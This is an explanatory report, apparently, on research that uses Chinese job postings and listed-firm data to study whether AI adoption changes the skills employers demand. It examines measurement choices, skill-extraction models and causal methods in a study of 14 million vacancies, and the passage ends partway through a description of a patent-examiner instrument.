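# AI and Skill Demand in Emerging Economies: Firm-Level Evidence from China

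## Job advertisements as evidence on AI and skills

A job posting, or job advertisement, is an employer's published offer of a job. Recruitment websites carry hundreds of millions of postings, and economists analyze them in bulk to study skill demand, meaning the skills, credentials and experience that employers ask for. Postings suit research on artificial intelligence (AI) because employers can rewrite them whenever they recruit, while official descriptions of occupations change only every few years. Most of this research covers the United States and Europe, but several very large studies of China have appeared since 2025, the largest with more than 750 million postings. Some of these studies follow only listed firms, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, usually a mainland Chinese (A-share) one.

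These studies examine whether firms that adopt AI ask for different skills. To find out, a researcher has to know what job postings leave out, find a way to measure each firm's AI use, and rule out other reasons why AI use and the skills requested might change together.

### What a posting records

A Chinese job posting has a title, a free-text description, and fields for details such as city, wage and education. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, collected 752.6 million postings from China's five leading recruitment platforms and found that 97.4% gave a wage range. About two thirds set an education requirement and half an experience requirement; most of the others state that any level will do. The description mixes requirements, which are what the candidate must be or have (such as a licence, or a certain age or gender), with tasks, which are what the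 person hired will do. Either can change without the other. When workers are plentiful, for example, an employer may start asking for a degree even though the work is the same.

Job advertisements do not record hires. Work Shift's *Job postings aren't jobs* points out that some firms advertise to collect CVs for jobs that do not exist, or after they have already chosen a candidate. Other firms hire without advertising. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (2009), which used a large survey of US employers, found that more than one in six hires happened without a vacancy. The relation between advertising and hiring also changes over time. Hiring Lab's *The internet has changed the way employers recruit* (2025) compares two periods in which the US hiring rate was 3.5%. The rate of job openings was 3.0% in early 2014 and 4.4% in the three months to April 2025.

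Postings also miss firms that retrain or promote their own staff, and most informal work. LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* compares about 11.5 million expired US postings with the job changes that workers reported in 2025. For most broad occupational groups, the shares of postings and job changes were within two percentage points of each other. Construction and extraction, however, had 6% of job changes but only 2% of postings, probably because subcontractors, union halls and informal contacts fill so many of those jobs. A bigger problem for research on AI is that postings overrepresent computer and mathematical occupations, which had 7% of postings and 4% of job changes, since an employer may advertise one remote software job in dozens of states.

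Job postings in China are also often repeated, with only 116 million different descriptions among the 752.6 million postings. Chen, Fang and colleagues count a description posted in thirty cities as thirty postings because they consider each copy a separate offer to a different set of job seekers. They accept that the total measures advertised demand, not the number of open jobs. Their yearly count rises from 30 million in 2022 to 287 million in 2025, partly because their coverage of the platforms grew, so they compare shares over time rather than raw totals.

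These gaps are less of a problem for studying skills than for studying employment. If a firm always fills a fifth of its jobs by word of mouth, its advertisements can still show a change in the skills it wants. But the advertisements can mislead when AI itself changes the gap, for instance when a firm responds to a new tool by retraining its staff and stops recruiting for the old role.

### Why researchers turn to listed firms

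A job posting gives little information about the employer beyond its name. Listed firms are far easier to study because they have to publish their accounts. For *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) gathered over 200 million postings from three platforms, Zhaopin, 51job and Liepin. Many belong to subsidiaries, which recruit under their own names, so the researchers used CSMAR, a database of Chinese company accounts, to trace each subsidiary to its listed parent. They then matched the parents and subsidiaries to the applicants named in a patent database. This let them compare the skills in each firm's postings each year with its AI patents, assets, profits, debts and research spending.

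Much of this information is missing for unlisted companies. If such a company asks for more skills as it uses more AI, a researcher cannot easily check whether the company's growth explains the increase.

### Work as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study technology and jobs mostly view an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A technology replaces some tasks, assists with others and creates new ones. *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* (2026), a study of 67 million Chinese job postings, uses Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's version of this view, which separates a displacement effect (machines take over tasks), a productivity effect (cheaper production raises demand for the work that remains) and a reinstatement effect (new tasks appear for people).

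The paper gives the example of a graphic designer at an online retailer. Generative AI raises the designer's output from 8 requests a day to 45, because the software does the manual execution and the designer supervises it. Skill in Photoshop becomes less important than before, while judging and correcting the results becomes more important, and the firm starts to want people in "digital operations" who can check material across several media. The figures are stylised, but they show why the net effect on jobs is so hard to predict. The retailer would need fewer than a fifth of its designers if the number of requests stayed the same, and would keep them all only if requests rose more than fivefold.

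This shift could appear in the firm's postings in two ways. The retailer might advertise for fewer designers, reducing design skills as a share of all the skills it asks for, or it might keep advertising for designers but change the content of the advertisements. A total for the whole firm combines both changes, and several disagreements among the Chinese studies arise because their methods measure different ones.

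Researchers who count tasks and skills in free text need a list to match the text against. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, has about 19,000 task statements, which it compiles from questionnaires into one national profile per occupation. ESCO, the European Commission's classification, covers occupations and skills in many languages and has 13,939 skills in the version that Chen, Sun and Yuan used. China's own occupational dictionary was first published in 1999 and fully revised in 2015 and 2022. It describes roughly 1,600 occupations in prose but has no task statements, so studies of China often use the foreign lists. A study that uses O*NET assigns a designer in Hangzhou the tasks that US questionnaires attribute to American designers, so any real difference between the two countries looks like a departure from the standard.

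### Four ways to measure a firm's AI

Most of these studies measure AI adoption, a firm's actual use of AI, only indirectly. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that the choice of measure can change the conclusion, because datasets differ in whether they capture invention or use, and whether they capture the AI that firms build or the AI they buy.

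Patents are public, dated and easy to link to a firm. Chen, Sun and Yuan measure a firm's AI capability by its accumulated stock of AI patent applications, giving older applications less weight. They acknowledge that this measure identifies firms that invent AI, not firms that use it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the professional services firm KPMG used an AI assistant in 2025. KPMG applied the assistant, which SAP sells alongside its business software, to 200,000 pages of its own records on past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving around ninety minutes a day. The project changed people's daily work but would have added nothing to KPMG's patent count, because KPMG trained no new model and devised no new method. A firm that used AI only in this way would appear in patent data to have no AI.

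Annual reports cover firms that buy AI as well as those that invent it. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) counts the AI terms in each report and takes the logarithm of one plus the total, but acknowledges that corporate disclosures do not reveal true AI integration. A raw count gives a vague ambition the same weight as a working system. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) tries to address this by extracting the paragraphs that contain AI terms and grading each firm from 1 (no mention of current adoption) to 5 (AI is a core component of strategy and financial performance).

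Grading does not help if the report is untrue. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes an anonymised manufacturer that announced AI defect detection on all 12 of its production lines. The firm's own product video showed an inspector going through the flagged components by hand. It had filed no AI patent applications in the previous eight quarters and posted no AI jobs. The video is much the strongest evidence, because a manufacturer that had bought a good inspection system, as KPMG bought its assistant, might also have no AI patents or vacancies.

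How common such exaggeration is matters more than any one case. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what US public firms said about AI in earnings calls between 2016 and 2024 with the AI staff visible in employees' résumés, and found that talk did not predict later investment in such staff, even over several years. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, report a similar gap for non-financial A-share firms from 2018 to mid-2025. Their result is only an indirect test of word counts, because their rhetoric score multiplies the frequency of AI words by a rating of how exaggerated the firm's investor slides are. Their index of real investment combines patents, capitalised AI assets and the pay of key technical staff, so it again misses much of the AI that firms buy from suppliers. *Caught up in the AI rat race* examines the opposite problem, "AI hushing", in which a firm understates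 its AI investment to avoid informing competitors.

Job postings for AI workers provide a third measure, which includes firms that employ specialists to work on AI but don't patent anything. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) built a version for the United States in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*. They scored each skill by how often it occurs in postings alongside machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing, then averaged the scores over each posting. They also used the most AI-related skills to find AI workers in a separate collection of résumés. The posting-based and résumé-based measures of a firm's AI were highly correlated.

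This approach misclassifies firms that staff their machine-learning teams through university partnerships and personal referrals, or get them by buying start-ups. Such hiring may be common in China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed 6.8 million Chinese postings and found that most AI-related ones sought junior people. It therefore suggested that employers find experienced staff through other channels. Firm size also distorts the measure. Indeed Hiring Lab counts a firm as an adopter if at least one of its postings mentions AI. By that rule, almost 6% of all firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, compared with half of the 1% of firms with the most postings. Some of that gap must be real, but some of it arises because a firm with thousands of postings has more chances to mention AI at least once.

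When the skills and AI measures both come from postings, a firm that starts writing more detailed advertisements will seem to want more skills and to have more AI, even if neither has changed.

AI exposure, the fourth measure, is the degree to which AI could do or assist the tasks of a job, whether or not the employer uses it. In one common method, described in the review *AI and jobs* (2025), researchers compare the text of patents with the text of occupational tasks, score each task by similarity, and average the scores for each occupation. Averaging those scores over a firm's jobs gives a score for the firm. *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* matches patents separately with routine tasks to measure what it calls displacement exposure, and with nonroutine tasks to measure augmentation exposure. The method can cover any firm with postings and does not depend on what managers choose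 to disclose. But it measures potential rather than actual use, so a design studio whose owners forbid generative tools would score as highly exposed. A salmon farm that uses off-the-shelf computer vision to count sea lice, one of Castellacci's hypothetical cases, would probably score low because most of its jobs consist of manual work.

*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) measures adoption about as directly as a record can, by matching the dates on which public firms first adopted OpenAI's Enterprise product to the firms' accounts. But it covers only one supplier, so a firm that bought a rival's product would count as a non-adopter. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that survey results depend on how the question is worded. According to Castellacci, 7% of US firms report using AI when the question is about producing goods or services, and 17% when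 it is about any business function.

### Telling cause from coincidence

Firms with more AI may ask for more skills simply because large and well-run firms do more of both. The Chinese studies use all three standard tools for addressing this problem.

Fixed effects are statistical controls that remove every lasting difference between firms, occupations, places or years. With firm fixed effects, the researcher compares each company only with itself in other years, so a company's long-standing habit of writing long advertisements doesn't affect the result. Year fixed effects remove changes that affected everybody at once, such as a recession. Changes particular to one firm in one period remain. If a new chief executive starts an AI programme and reforms recruitment in the same year, an analysis with fixed effects will still attribute the effects of the recruitment reform to AI.

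A difference-in-differences design compares the change in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a natural dividing line between the before and after periods. In an invented example, the share of designer postings asking for editorial judgement rises from 20% to 32% after the release, while the share for warehouse keepers, whose work ChatGPT barely affects, rises from 10% to 14%. The estimated effect is 12 percentage points minus 4, or 8 points. This estimate is valid only if the two shares would otherwise have changed in parallel, and a slump in advertising that affected only designers would make it invalid.

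An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation that shifts the cause, here a firm's AI, and affects the outcome through no other route. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues needed one because they wanted to know whether AI makes firms grow, and growing firms can afford more AI. They used hiring ties from before 2010, when some firms had recruited from universities that were strong in AI research. When those universities later produced more AI graduates, the same firms could recruit them more easily. The comparison relies on the part of a firm's AI that came from these ties. The weak point is always the condition that there is no other route, since such universities might also supply better programmers of every kind. The researchers checked the universities' general strength in computer science and overall ranking, and their result held, though such checks can make other routes less plausible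 without ruling them all out.

Methods of this kind cannot correct a poor measure. Even a perfect instrument for AI patents would estimate the effect of inventing AI, not the effect of buying it.

### Who is missing from Chinese postings

Chen, Fang and colleagues compared their job postings with China's 2020 population census. The table shows part of this comparison. City tiers rank Chinese cities from tier 1, the largest centres such as Beijing and Shanghai, down to tier 6.

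| Group | Share of employment, 2020 census (%) | Share of postings, 2022–2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tier-1 and tier-2 cities | 20.0 | 54.8 |
| Tier-6 localities | 49.2 | 19.7 |
| Agriculture | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| Construction | 11.3 | 2.0 |
| Wholesale and retail | 14.1 | 6.0 |
| Manufacturing | 18.1 | 26.4 |
| Leasing and business services | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Information and software | 1.7 | 13.0 |
| Professionals and technicians (occupation) | 10.4 | 21.0 |
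| Production workers (occupation) | 25.8 | 19.9 |

Job postings in China are heavily skewed by city and industry. Tier-1 and tier-2 cities have a fifth of the country's employment but more than half of its postings. Information and software's share of postings is nearly eight times its share of employment, while agriculture has about a fifth of employment but almost no postings.

Part of this difference between the postings and the census would appear even if the platforms carried every vacancy in China. The census counts people in jobs, while postings record attempts to fill them, so an occupation that people leave often produces more advertisements per worker than one where they stay for decades. Farmers and shopkeepers who work for themselves do not advertise jobs. The comparison therefore describes the makeup of the postings well but is a poor guide to how many vacancies the platforms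 miss. Whatever the cause of the difference, the data are most plentiful for office and software work in big cities, where AI exposure tends to be high, so an unweighted average over all postings probably overstates the change that a typical Chinese worker faces. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but weighting cannot account for farm workers if the sample has none.

Limiting the sample to listed firms narrows it further. Chen, Sun and Yuan went from over 200 million postings to 14 million, partly because they also cut the period from nine years to five. Their three platforms serve mainly white-collar and professional occupations, so production workers are scarcer in this sample than in the broader data. An A-share sample also omits some leading Chinese technology employers, including Huawei, which is unlisted, and Tencent, which is listed in Hong Kong.

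Almost all small employers are missing, except those that belong to a listed group. Firms with 100 or fewer employees account for at least 34% of postings in the five-platform data. Their absence could change the findings. *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development*, which includes firms of all sizes, finds that the main shift in skill demand is concentrated among small firms with low entry requirements.

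## The study of 14 million listed-firm vacancies: how skills and AI are measured

Chen, Sun and Yuan studied whether firms ask for different skills as they become more capable in AI. They report that such firms list more skills, including some that official standards do not yet attach to the job. The finding depends on a count of the skills that several language models extract from each firm's postings, and on the firm's stock of patent applications as a proxy for its AI capability.

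The postings date from 2018 to 2022 and belong to listed firms and their subsidiaries. After removing duplicates, the researchers grouped the postings by firm, occupation and year. One group might contain all of a carmaker's 2020 postings for accountants, for example. The 14 million postings form about 450,000 groups, with an average of about 31 postings each.

### Stable occupations, changing tasks

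Official lists of occupations change slowly. Chen, Sun and Yuan compared successive versions and found that 96% of ESCO's occupations and 86% of O*NET's stayed the same between 2018 and 2022, as did 90% of those in China's occupational dictionary between 2015 and 2022. The O*NET figure is lower partly because a reorganisation of the underlying US classification split and merged some occupations.

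The tasks listed under each occupation change faster. Of the occupations the researchers could match one to one between the 2018 and 2022 versions of O*NET, 46% had a different set of tasks. Hand packers and team assemblers were among the most changed, as were dietitians and advertising managers. In many cases, a task went from being central to the job to being peripheral, or the reverse.

The 46% includes every occupation in which any task differs, so it does not show how much of the work changed. It also depends on when O*NET updates its lists. Chen, Fang and colleagues note that the task list for computer programmers hardly changed between the 2015 and 2026 releases, although programmers' actual work changed more than once. A list may stay the same only because nobody has revised it, or change years after the work did. The same comparison is impossible for China's dictionary because it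 lists no tasks.

The study fixes occupations at their 2018 definitions and looks for new skills within them. This design makes sense if occupations are stable while their content changes.

### One posting, step by step

Suppose a subsidiary of a listed dairy company advertises for a "Nutrition consultant, infant formula (weekends off)". The posting, its skills and its scores are invented, but the steps are the ones used in the study.

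**Assigning an occupation.** A language model converts the job title into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions. The researchers measure this with cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\mathbf{e}_a\cdot\mathbf{e}_b}{\|\mathbf{e}_a\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it means that only direction matters. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24, each length is 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Identical directions give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The posting is assigned to the O*NET occupation with the most similar title, however low the similarity, because every posting needs an occupation. Here that is "Dietitians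 and Nutritionists".

Chinese job advertisements use commas, semicolons and line breaks almost interchangeably, so punctuation doesn't reliably show where a sentence ends. The researchers therefore split the text with a model that predicts, at each character, whether a new sentence begins.

A classifier estimates the probability that each sentence in a vacancy describes a skill, and the researchers drop any sentence that scores below 0.5. This removes company history and benefits, along with required degrees and years of experience. The study would therefore not detect a firm starting to ask for a master's degree instead of a bachelor's.

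**Matching sentences to skills.** The researchers trained a second embedding model to compare each remaining sentence with every ESCO skill. They assign each sentence up to five skills whose similarity to it exceeds 0.6.

The researchers built a baseline set of skills for each occupation by collecting every ESCO skill with a similarity of at least 0.6 to any of the occupation's O*NET tasks. They classed skills in this set as occupation-aligned and all others as non-aligned.

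| Sentence in the invented posting | Kept? | Matched skill (similarity) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have made milk powder for thirty years." | No | | |
| "Bachelor's degree or above." | No | | |
| "Advise parents on feeding their babies." | Yes | Give nutrition advice (0.82) | Aligned |
| "Present our products in livestreams and win repeat orders." | Yes | Present products (0.74); build customer loyalty (0.66) | Non-aligned |
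| "Weekends off, five social insurances." | No | | |

The consultant in this posting is mostly a salesperson. If the first step had chosen a sales occupation, the two selling skills would probably be aligned and the nutrition advice would not. A wrong occupation therefore puts a posting in the wrong group and also changes which of its skills look new.

The researchers built a second baseline from the 2022 versions of O*NET and ESCO. They call a skill forward-looking if it is missing from an occupation's 2018 set but present in its 2022 set. For example, "present products" might qualify for dietitians if O*NET had given them a task about promoting products online by 2022. But the cut-off makes this category sensitive to wording. Rephrasing a task could raise a skill's similarity from 0.59 to 0.61 and make the skill forward-looking, even if the work hadn't changed.

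### Training a model to recognise skills

Earlier studies mostly searched postings for keywords. Chen, Sun and Yuan object that the results depend on how a posting is worded. A keyword search finds three skills in "proficiency in Python and R for data analysis" but only one in "proficiency in relevant software for data analysis", though the two jobs may need the same abilities. It also misses skills that are only implied, such as good English when an employer wants someone able to publish independently in leading international journals.

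Their alternative is contrastive learning, which trains a model on pairs of texts that do or do not belong together. During training, the model sees a sentence, a skill that the sentence expresses, and several skills that it doesn't. The training adjusts the embeddings to reduce a penalty, which for one sentence is:

$$L=\bigl(1-\text{sim}(s,k^{+})\bigr)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\ \text{sim}(s,k_j^{-})-0.5\bigr)$$

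Here *s* is the sentence, *k*⁺ is the right skill, and the *k*⁻ are the *N* wrong ones. Suppose the right skill has a similarity of 0.7 and two wrong skills have 0.65 and 0.2. The right skill adds 0.3 to the penalty because its similarity is 0.3 short of 1. The first wrong skill's similarity exceeds 0.5 by 0.15, and the second adds nothing because its similarity is below 0.5. Averaging over the two wrong skills gives a total penalty of 0.3 + 0.15/2 = 0.375. After many adjustments to reduce this penalty, sentences end up close to the skills they express even when they share no words with them.

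This takes many labelled sentences, and nobody had labelled Chinese postings with ESCO skills on that scale. The researchers therefore had a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write the sentences, as Decorte and colleagues (2023) had done for English in *Extreme Multi-Label Skill Extraction Training using Large Language Models*. Sun (2026), one of the three researchers, describes the Chinese version in *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction*. Sun translated the ESCO skills into Chinese and told DeepSeek to act as an experienced writer of recruitment advertisements. Given a skill's name and definition, the model produced about a hundred sentences that an employer might use to ask for that skill. Sun also requested sentences that combine two related skills and sentences that mention no skill. For the main study, the researchers varied the level of the skill from beginner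 to advanced.

Sentences written to order are tidier than real ones, so the method has to be tested on real advertisements. On 1,000 real sentences, half of which mentioned skills, Sun's filter was right 87.5% of the time. It kept 58 sentences it should have dropped and dropped 67 it should have kept. Sun then ran the whole procedure on real postings from a hand-labelled set of 500 and measured its performance with F1. This score combines the share of predicted skills that are correct with the share of correct skills that the model finds, and equals 1 when both are perfect. F1 was 0.72 for each posting's top five skills alone and 0.80 at the model's default threshold. The most common error was missing a skill.

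These scores are good for a list of nearly 14,000 skills, but they come from a slightly different procedure than the main study's. Sun splits sentences at punctuation marks and trains the filter on DeepSeek's sentences, while the main study uses a segmentation model and trains its filter on real sentences that research assistants labelled.

People also disagree about what counts as a skill in a Chinese posting. In *Chinese-SkillSpan*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked two trained annotators to mark the skills in 100 samples, using the same written rules. Their F1 agreement was 0.53 when a match required exactly the same words, and only 0.62 when overlapping phrases counted. Much of the disagreement was over where a skill begins and ends. General abilities such as teamwork were the hardest for language models to find. Marking phrases is a different task from choosing ESCO skills, but the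 result suggests that some of any skill extractor's errors are matters of opinion. A constant error would do little harm to a study of changes over time, but one that depends on writing style could do more, since firms may change how they write postings as they adopt AI.

### Adding up the skills

For each firm, occupation and year, the researchers add up the skills in all the postings. The dairy company's posting contains one aligned and two non-aligned skills. If the company runs it once in 2019 and in ten cities in 2020, and none of the ten is removed as a duplicate, its aligned count rises from 1 to 10 and its non-aligned count from 2 to 20, even though it wants the same skills in both years. The measure therefore reflects both the skills firms ask for and the number of postings they run, so a firm that is expanding will appear to demand more skills.

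The averages that Chen, Sun and Yuan report are hard to reconcile with this formula. The median posting has 10 skills, so with about 31 postings per group, a typical total should be around 300 skills. Yet they report an average of 12.4 aligned skills per group. Either only about 4% of the skills firms request match the occupation's baseline, which would make the baseline an odd description of Chinese jobs, or the researchers calculated the average in some other way.

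### Chinese titles and an English model

The first step, choosing an occupation from the job title, is probably the weakest. Chen, Sun and Yuan state that they use the same embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for job titles as for comparing O*NET tasks with ESCO skills. They don't mention translating the titles, which are in Chinese.

The model is a poor choice for Chinese. Its developers' documentation, Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, lists it as a general-purpose model and groups models that handle Chinese separately as multilingual. According to a copy of the model's description, Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, 62% of its 1.17 billion training pairs are Reddit comments, and most of the rest come from other largely English sources such as Stack Exchange. The model's own page tags its language as "English". When hswu (2024) asked on that page whether the model supports Chinese,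 in *支持中文吗* ("Does it support Chinese?"), another user replied that it had performed badly in a test.

The blog post *A Brief Introduction to Tokenizer Models* (2025) reports a small test in which the model was given the Chinese for "This is a test sentence." Before the model can compute an embedding, the software looks up each character in the model's vocabulary. Six of the eight characters were missing, and the software replaced each with the same "unknown" marker. Two different jobs would therefore be assigned to the same occupation if their titles had the same length and consisted only of missing characters, because the model would receive identical input for both.

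The researchers may have translated the titles without mentioning it. If they did not translate them, many postings were probably assigned to the wrong occupation, which would make the division into aligned and non-aligned skills unreliable. The total number of skills would be less affected, because the extraction model was built on a Chinese language model and does not depend on the occupation.

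Random mistakes of this kind would mostly add noise to the results. The mistakes could also vary with a firm's use of AI, which would be a bigger problem. Chinese technology jobs often have titles that include Latin letters, such as "AI" or "Java", which the English model can process. A firm that moves into AI might then have more of its postings matched to the right occupation, and its measured aligned skills would rise even if its requirements stayed the same.

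*Multilingual JobBERT for Cross-Lingual Job Title Matching* (Decorte, De Lange and Van Hautte, 2025) presents a better model, trained on 5.3 million US job titles and their translations into Chinese, German and Spanish. For Chinese titles, 72% of the five nearest matches were relevant, compared with 60% for the general multilingual model it was built on. Matching English titles to Chinese ones worked almost as well as matching English titles to each other.

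However, that test was easier than the real task. It used a public benchmark, which Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025*. They collected English job titles from real applications, removed company names, locations and codes, and had professional linguists translate them. Real Chinese titles are much messier. Chen, Fang and colleagues quote one that reads "Love to win—sales rep—five insurances".

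Extra words of this kind cause errors in embedding matches even when the model represents each word's meaning correctly. Chen, Fang and colleagues tested several ways of assigning occupations on a sample of job titles they had labelled by hand. They found that embedding matches depend on the words for the industry rather than those for the job. A "health-checkup client manager", who sells medical examinations, was matched to clinical-laboratory physicians instead of sales agents. The dairy company's nutrition consultant could be misclassified in the same way.

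Six leading language models did worse when asked to recall the official occupation code, giving invented or mismatched codes for 80–100% of job titles. Accuracy was good when a model could choose from the official catalogue or a shortlist drawn from it, but Chen, Fang and colleagues estimated the cost at about 9.7 million yuan per 100 million titles. At that rate, 14 million titles would cost nearly 1.4 million yuan, or less if the researchers paid only once for repeated titles.

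Chen, Fang and colleagues avoided classifying each posting separately by using the platforms' own job categories. Employers usually post a job under a category, such as "Internet/AI > back-end development > .NET". There are only thousands of these categories, so a strong language model can assign each one to an official occupation once, and every posting in the category gets that occupation. Errors remain where an employer picks the wrong category or none. Chen, Sun and Yuan could have used the same approach if they collected the platforms' categories, though they do not list them among their data.

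### American tasks and European skills

O*NET and ESCO are both available in English, so comparing O*NET tasks with ESCO skills raises no language problem, but it adds another layer of approximate matching. ESCO has its own links between occupations and skills, which Gasco and colleagues used to generate training data for their benchmark. Chen, Sun and Yuan consider these links not comparable to what O*NET offers, so they infer their own from similarity scores.

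Because O*NET describes American jobs, selling counts as non-aligned for a nutrition consultant even if Chinese dairy companies have always expected it. Occupation fixed effects remove such a difference only if it stays constant over time. If livestream selling spread through Chinese consumer-goods firms during these years for reasons unrelated to AI, those firms could appear to be moving beyond the standards for their occupations.

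ESCO also limits the study because a skill with no European label either goes uncounted or gets the nearest available label. This matters most for forward-looking skills, since the study can detect a new skill only if ESCO already has a name for it. Chen, Fang and colleagues similarly object that any fixed list drawn up by experts will miss work that is new to the market, so they build their own vocabulary from the words Chinese employers use.

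### The stock of AI patents

Measuring AI is much simpler than measuring skills. The researchers count patent applications that carry at least one classification code for an AI field such as machine learning, neural networks, computer vision or natural language processing. They count applications rather than granted patents because approval can take several years, so granted patents would miss much of the recent work. However, the count also includes applications that the patent office later rejects.

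Knowledge loses value as technology moves on, so each year the researchers write off 15% of the existing stock before adding new applications:

$$\text{AI stock}_{t}=0.85\times\text{AI stock}_{t-1}+\text{new applications}_{t}$$

A firm with a stock of 100 at the end of 2019 keeps 85 of it after 15% depreciation in 2020, and filing 20 applications that year raises its stock to 105. With 30 more applications in 2021, the stock reaches 89.25 + 30 = 119.25, and with none in 2022 it falls to about 101.4. At this rate, an application loses half its weight in a little over four years. The 15% rate is a convention from research on the value of corporate R&D, not an estimate of how fast AI knowledge becomes outdated in China.

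The stock counts a firm's AI inventions rather than its use of AI, so a camera maker with hundreds of computer-vision patents would have a high stock even if its personnel department wrote every job advertisement without AI. This fits poorly with the researchers' explanation of their results, which is that AI helps firms understand and describe the jobs they need to fill.

Chen, Sun and Yuan expect the mismatch between inventing and using AI to make their estimates too small, which would be true if the mismatch were random. But a firm that files more AI patents is often building up a research department, and its advertisements for researchers may list many specialised skills whether or not anyone else in the firm uses AI.

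## The study of 14 million listed-firm vacancies: results and causal claims

Chen, Sun and Yuan find that firms list more skills in their postings when they have a larger stock of AI patent applications, and they conclude that AI capability causes the increase. The association is small. The causal claim is much less secure than the association, because the number of skills they count also rises with the number of advertisements a firm places, and because their instrumental variable has several problems.

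### The main estimate

The regression has one observation for each group of postings, meaning one firm, one occupation and one year:

$$\ln(1+S_{fot})=a_f+b_o+c_t+\beta A_{ft}+\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{X}_{ft}+u_{fot}$$

Here *S* is the number of skills, *A* is the AI stock, and *f*, *o* and *t* stand for the firm, occupation and year. The outcome is the logarithm of one plus the number of skills, which keeps groups with no skills in the sample. The terms *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed effects for firms, occupations and years. **X** contains four measures from the firm's accounts (assets, return on assets, debt and research spending), with coefficients **d**, and *u* is the error term. The researchers run the regression once for occupation-aligned skills and once for non-aligned skills.

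The coefficient β is 0.0002 in both cases, over about 450,500 groups. Because the outcome is a logarithm, one more application in the AI stock goes with about 0.02% more listed skills. The standard deviation of the stock, a measure of how widely it varies in the sample, is about 150 applications. An increase of that size goes with about 3% more skills (150 × 0.0002 = 0.03).

Chen, Sun and Yuan consider this a substantial effect. They calculate that a firm at the 75th percentile of AI capability lists about 0.4 more aligned skills per posting than one at the 25th, when the median posting lists 10 skills in total. However, 0.4 is about 3% of 12.4, their average for a whole group of postings. Spread over the 31 postings in an average group, 0.4 is one extra aligned skill in roughly every 80 postings. Most listed firms also probably couldn't increase their AI patent applications by 150, since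 a few companies usually hold most of the patents in any field.

The estimate for aligned skills is imprecise, and less firm than the one for non-aligned skills. With a standard error of 0.0001, its 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about 6%. When the researchers assume the AI stock depreciates faster, at 20% or 30% a year, the estimate stays at 0.0002 but is significant only at the 10% level.

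Adding firm fixed effects leaves β unchanged, and Chen, Sun and Yuan infer that the association comes from changes within firms, not from lasting differences between them. But adding the firm effects also leaves the share of variation that the model explains at 44.6%, while adding the four financial measures raises it to 50.6%. This is odd, because lasting differences between firms, such as how heavily they advertise, usually explain far more than yearly changes in their accounts. The firm effects may have entered the calculation only together with the financial measures. If so, the final estimate would still stand, but its stability would no longer be evidence about changes within firms.

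### More skills or more advertisements?

The outcome is a total over all of a group's postings, so additional postings raise it even if the content of a typical posting stays the same. The average group has 31 postings, so a firm could produce the whole 3% increase by adding one posting per group.

AI patents and job advertisements could easily rise together because a firm that is doing well can afford more research and more staff. Fixed effects do not remove this influence, since firms do well at different times. Controlling for assets helps somewhat, but a firm may recruit heavily well before its expansion appears in its accounts.

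Chen, Sun and Yuan present their robustness checks as support for their finding, but the checks also fit this simpler explanation. The researchers tried similarity thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for deciding which skills belong to an occupation, with higher thresholds giving each occupation fewer aligned skills. The estimate for aligned skills was 0.0002 at all three thresholds, and also when they sorted the postings into ESCO occupations instead of O*NET ones. An extra advertisement would have this effect, since it raises every count by about the same proportion, however the researcher defines the skills. The researchers explain the stable estimate by noting that it comes from changes in each firm's AI stock, which do not depend on the threshold, but the skills on the other side of the equation do depend on it.

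The researchers also tested whether firms with more AI write longer advertisements. Controlling for the average length of a posting barely changed the estimates, and they conclude that AI affects the content of the descriptions and not merely their volume. But this control doesn't account for the number of advertisements. If a firm doubles its postings using the same template, its skill count doubles while the average length stays the same.

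The mix of occupations a firm recruits for could also affect the results. The regression includes separate effects for firms and for occupations, but not for each occupation within each firm. If a carmaker with a growing AI stock starts recruiting many software developers, those postings can raise its estimated demand for skills even if its postings for accountants and mechanics stay the same.

Dividing the number of skills by the number of postings, or controlling for the number of postings, would largely resolve the issue. Chen, Sun and Yuan have the data to do both but report neither for their main result.

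### Patent examiners as an instrument

A better outcome measure would still not establish cause. Far-sighted managers, for example, might both invest in AI and put more effort into recruitment. Chen, Sun and Yuan therefore look for differences in AI patenting that managers do not control. They rely on differences between patent examiners, adapting a method that Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams used to study patents on the human genome.

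China's patent office assigns applications to examiners by technical field and order of arrival. Some examiners approve more applications than others, so a firm may be lucky or unlucky in the ones it gets. The researchers use this luck in four steps:

1. For each examiner, they calculate the share of non-AI applications that the examiner granted between 2010 and 2017. They leave out AI applications so that a firm's own AI work cannot affect the score.
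2. For each firm and year, they average the scores of the examiners who received the firm's AI applications. If a firm files three applications and the examiners' grant rates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its leniency score for that year is 0.6.
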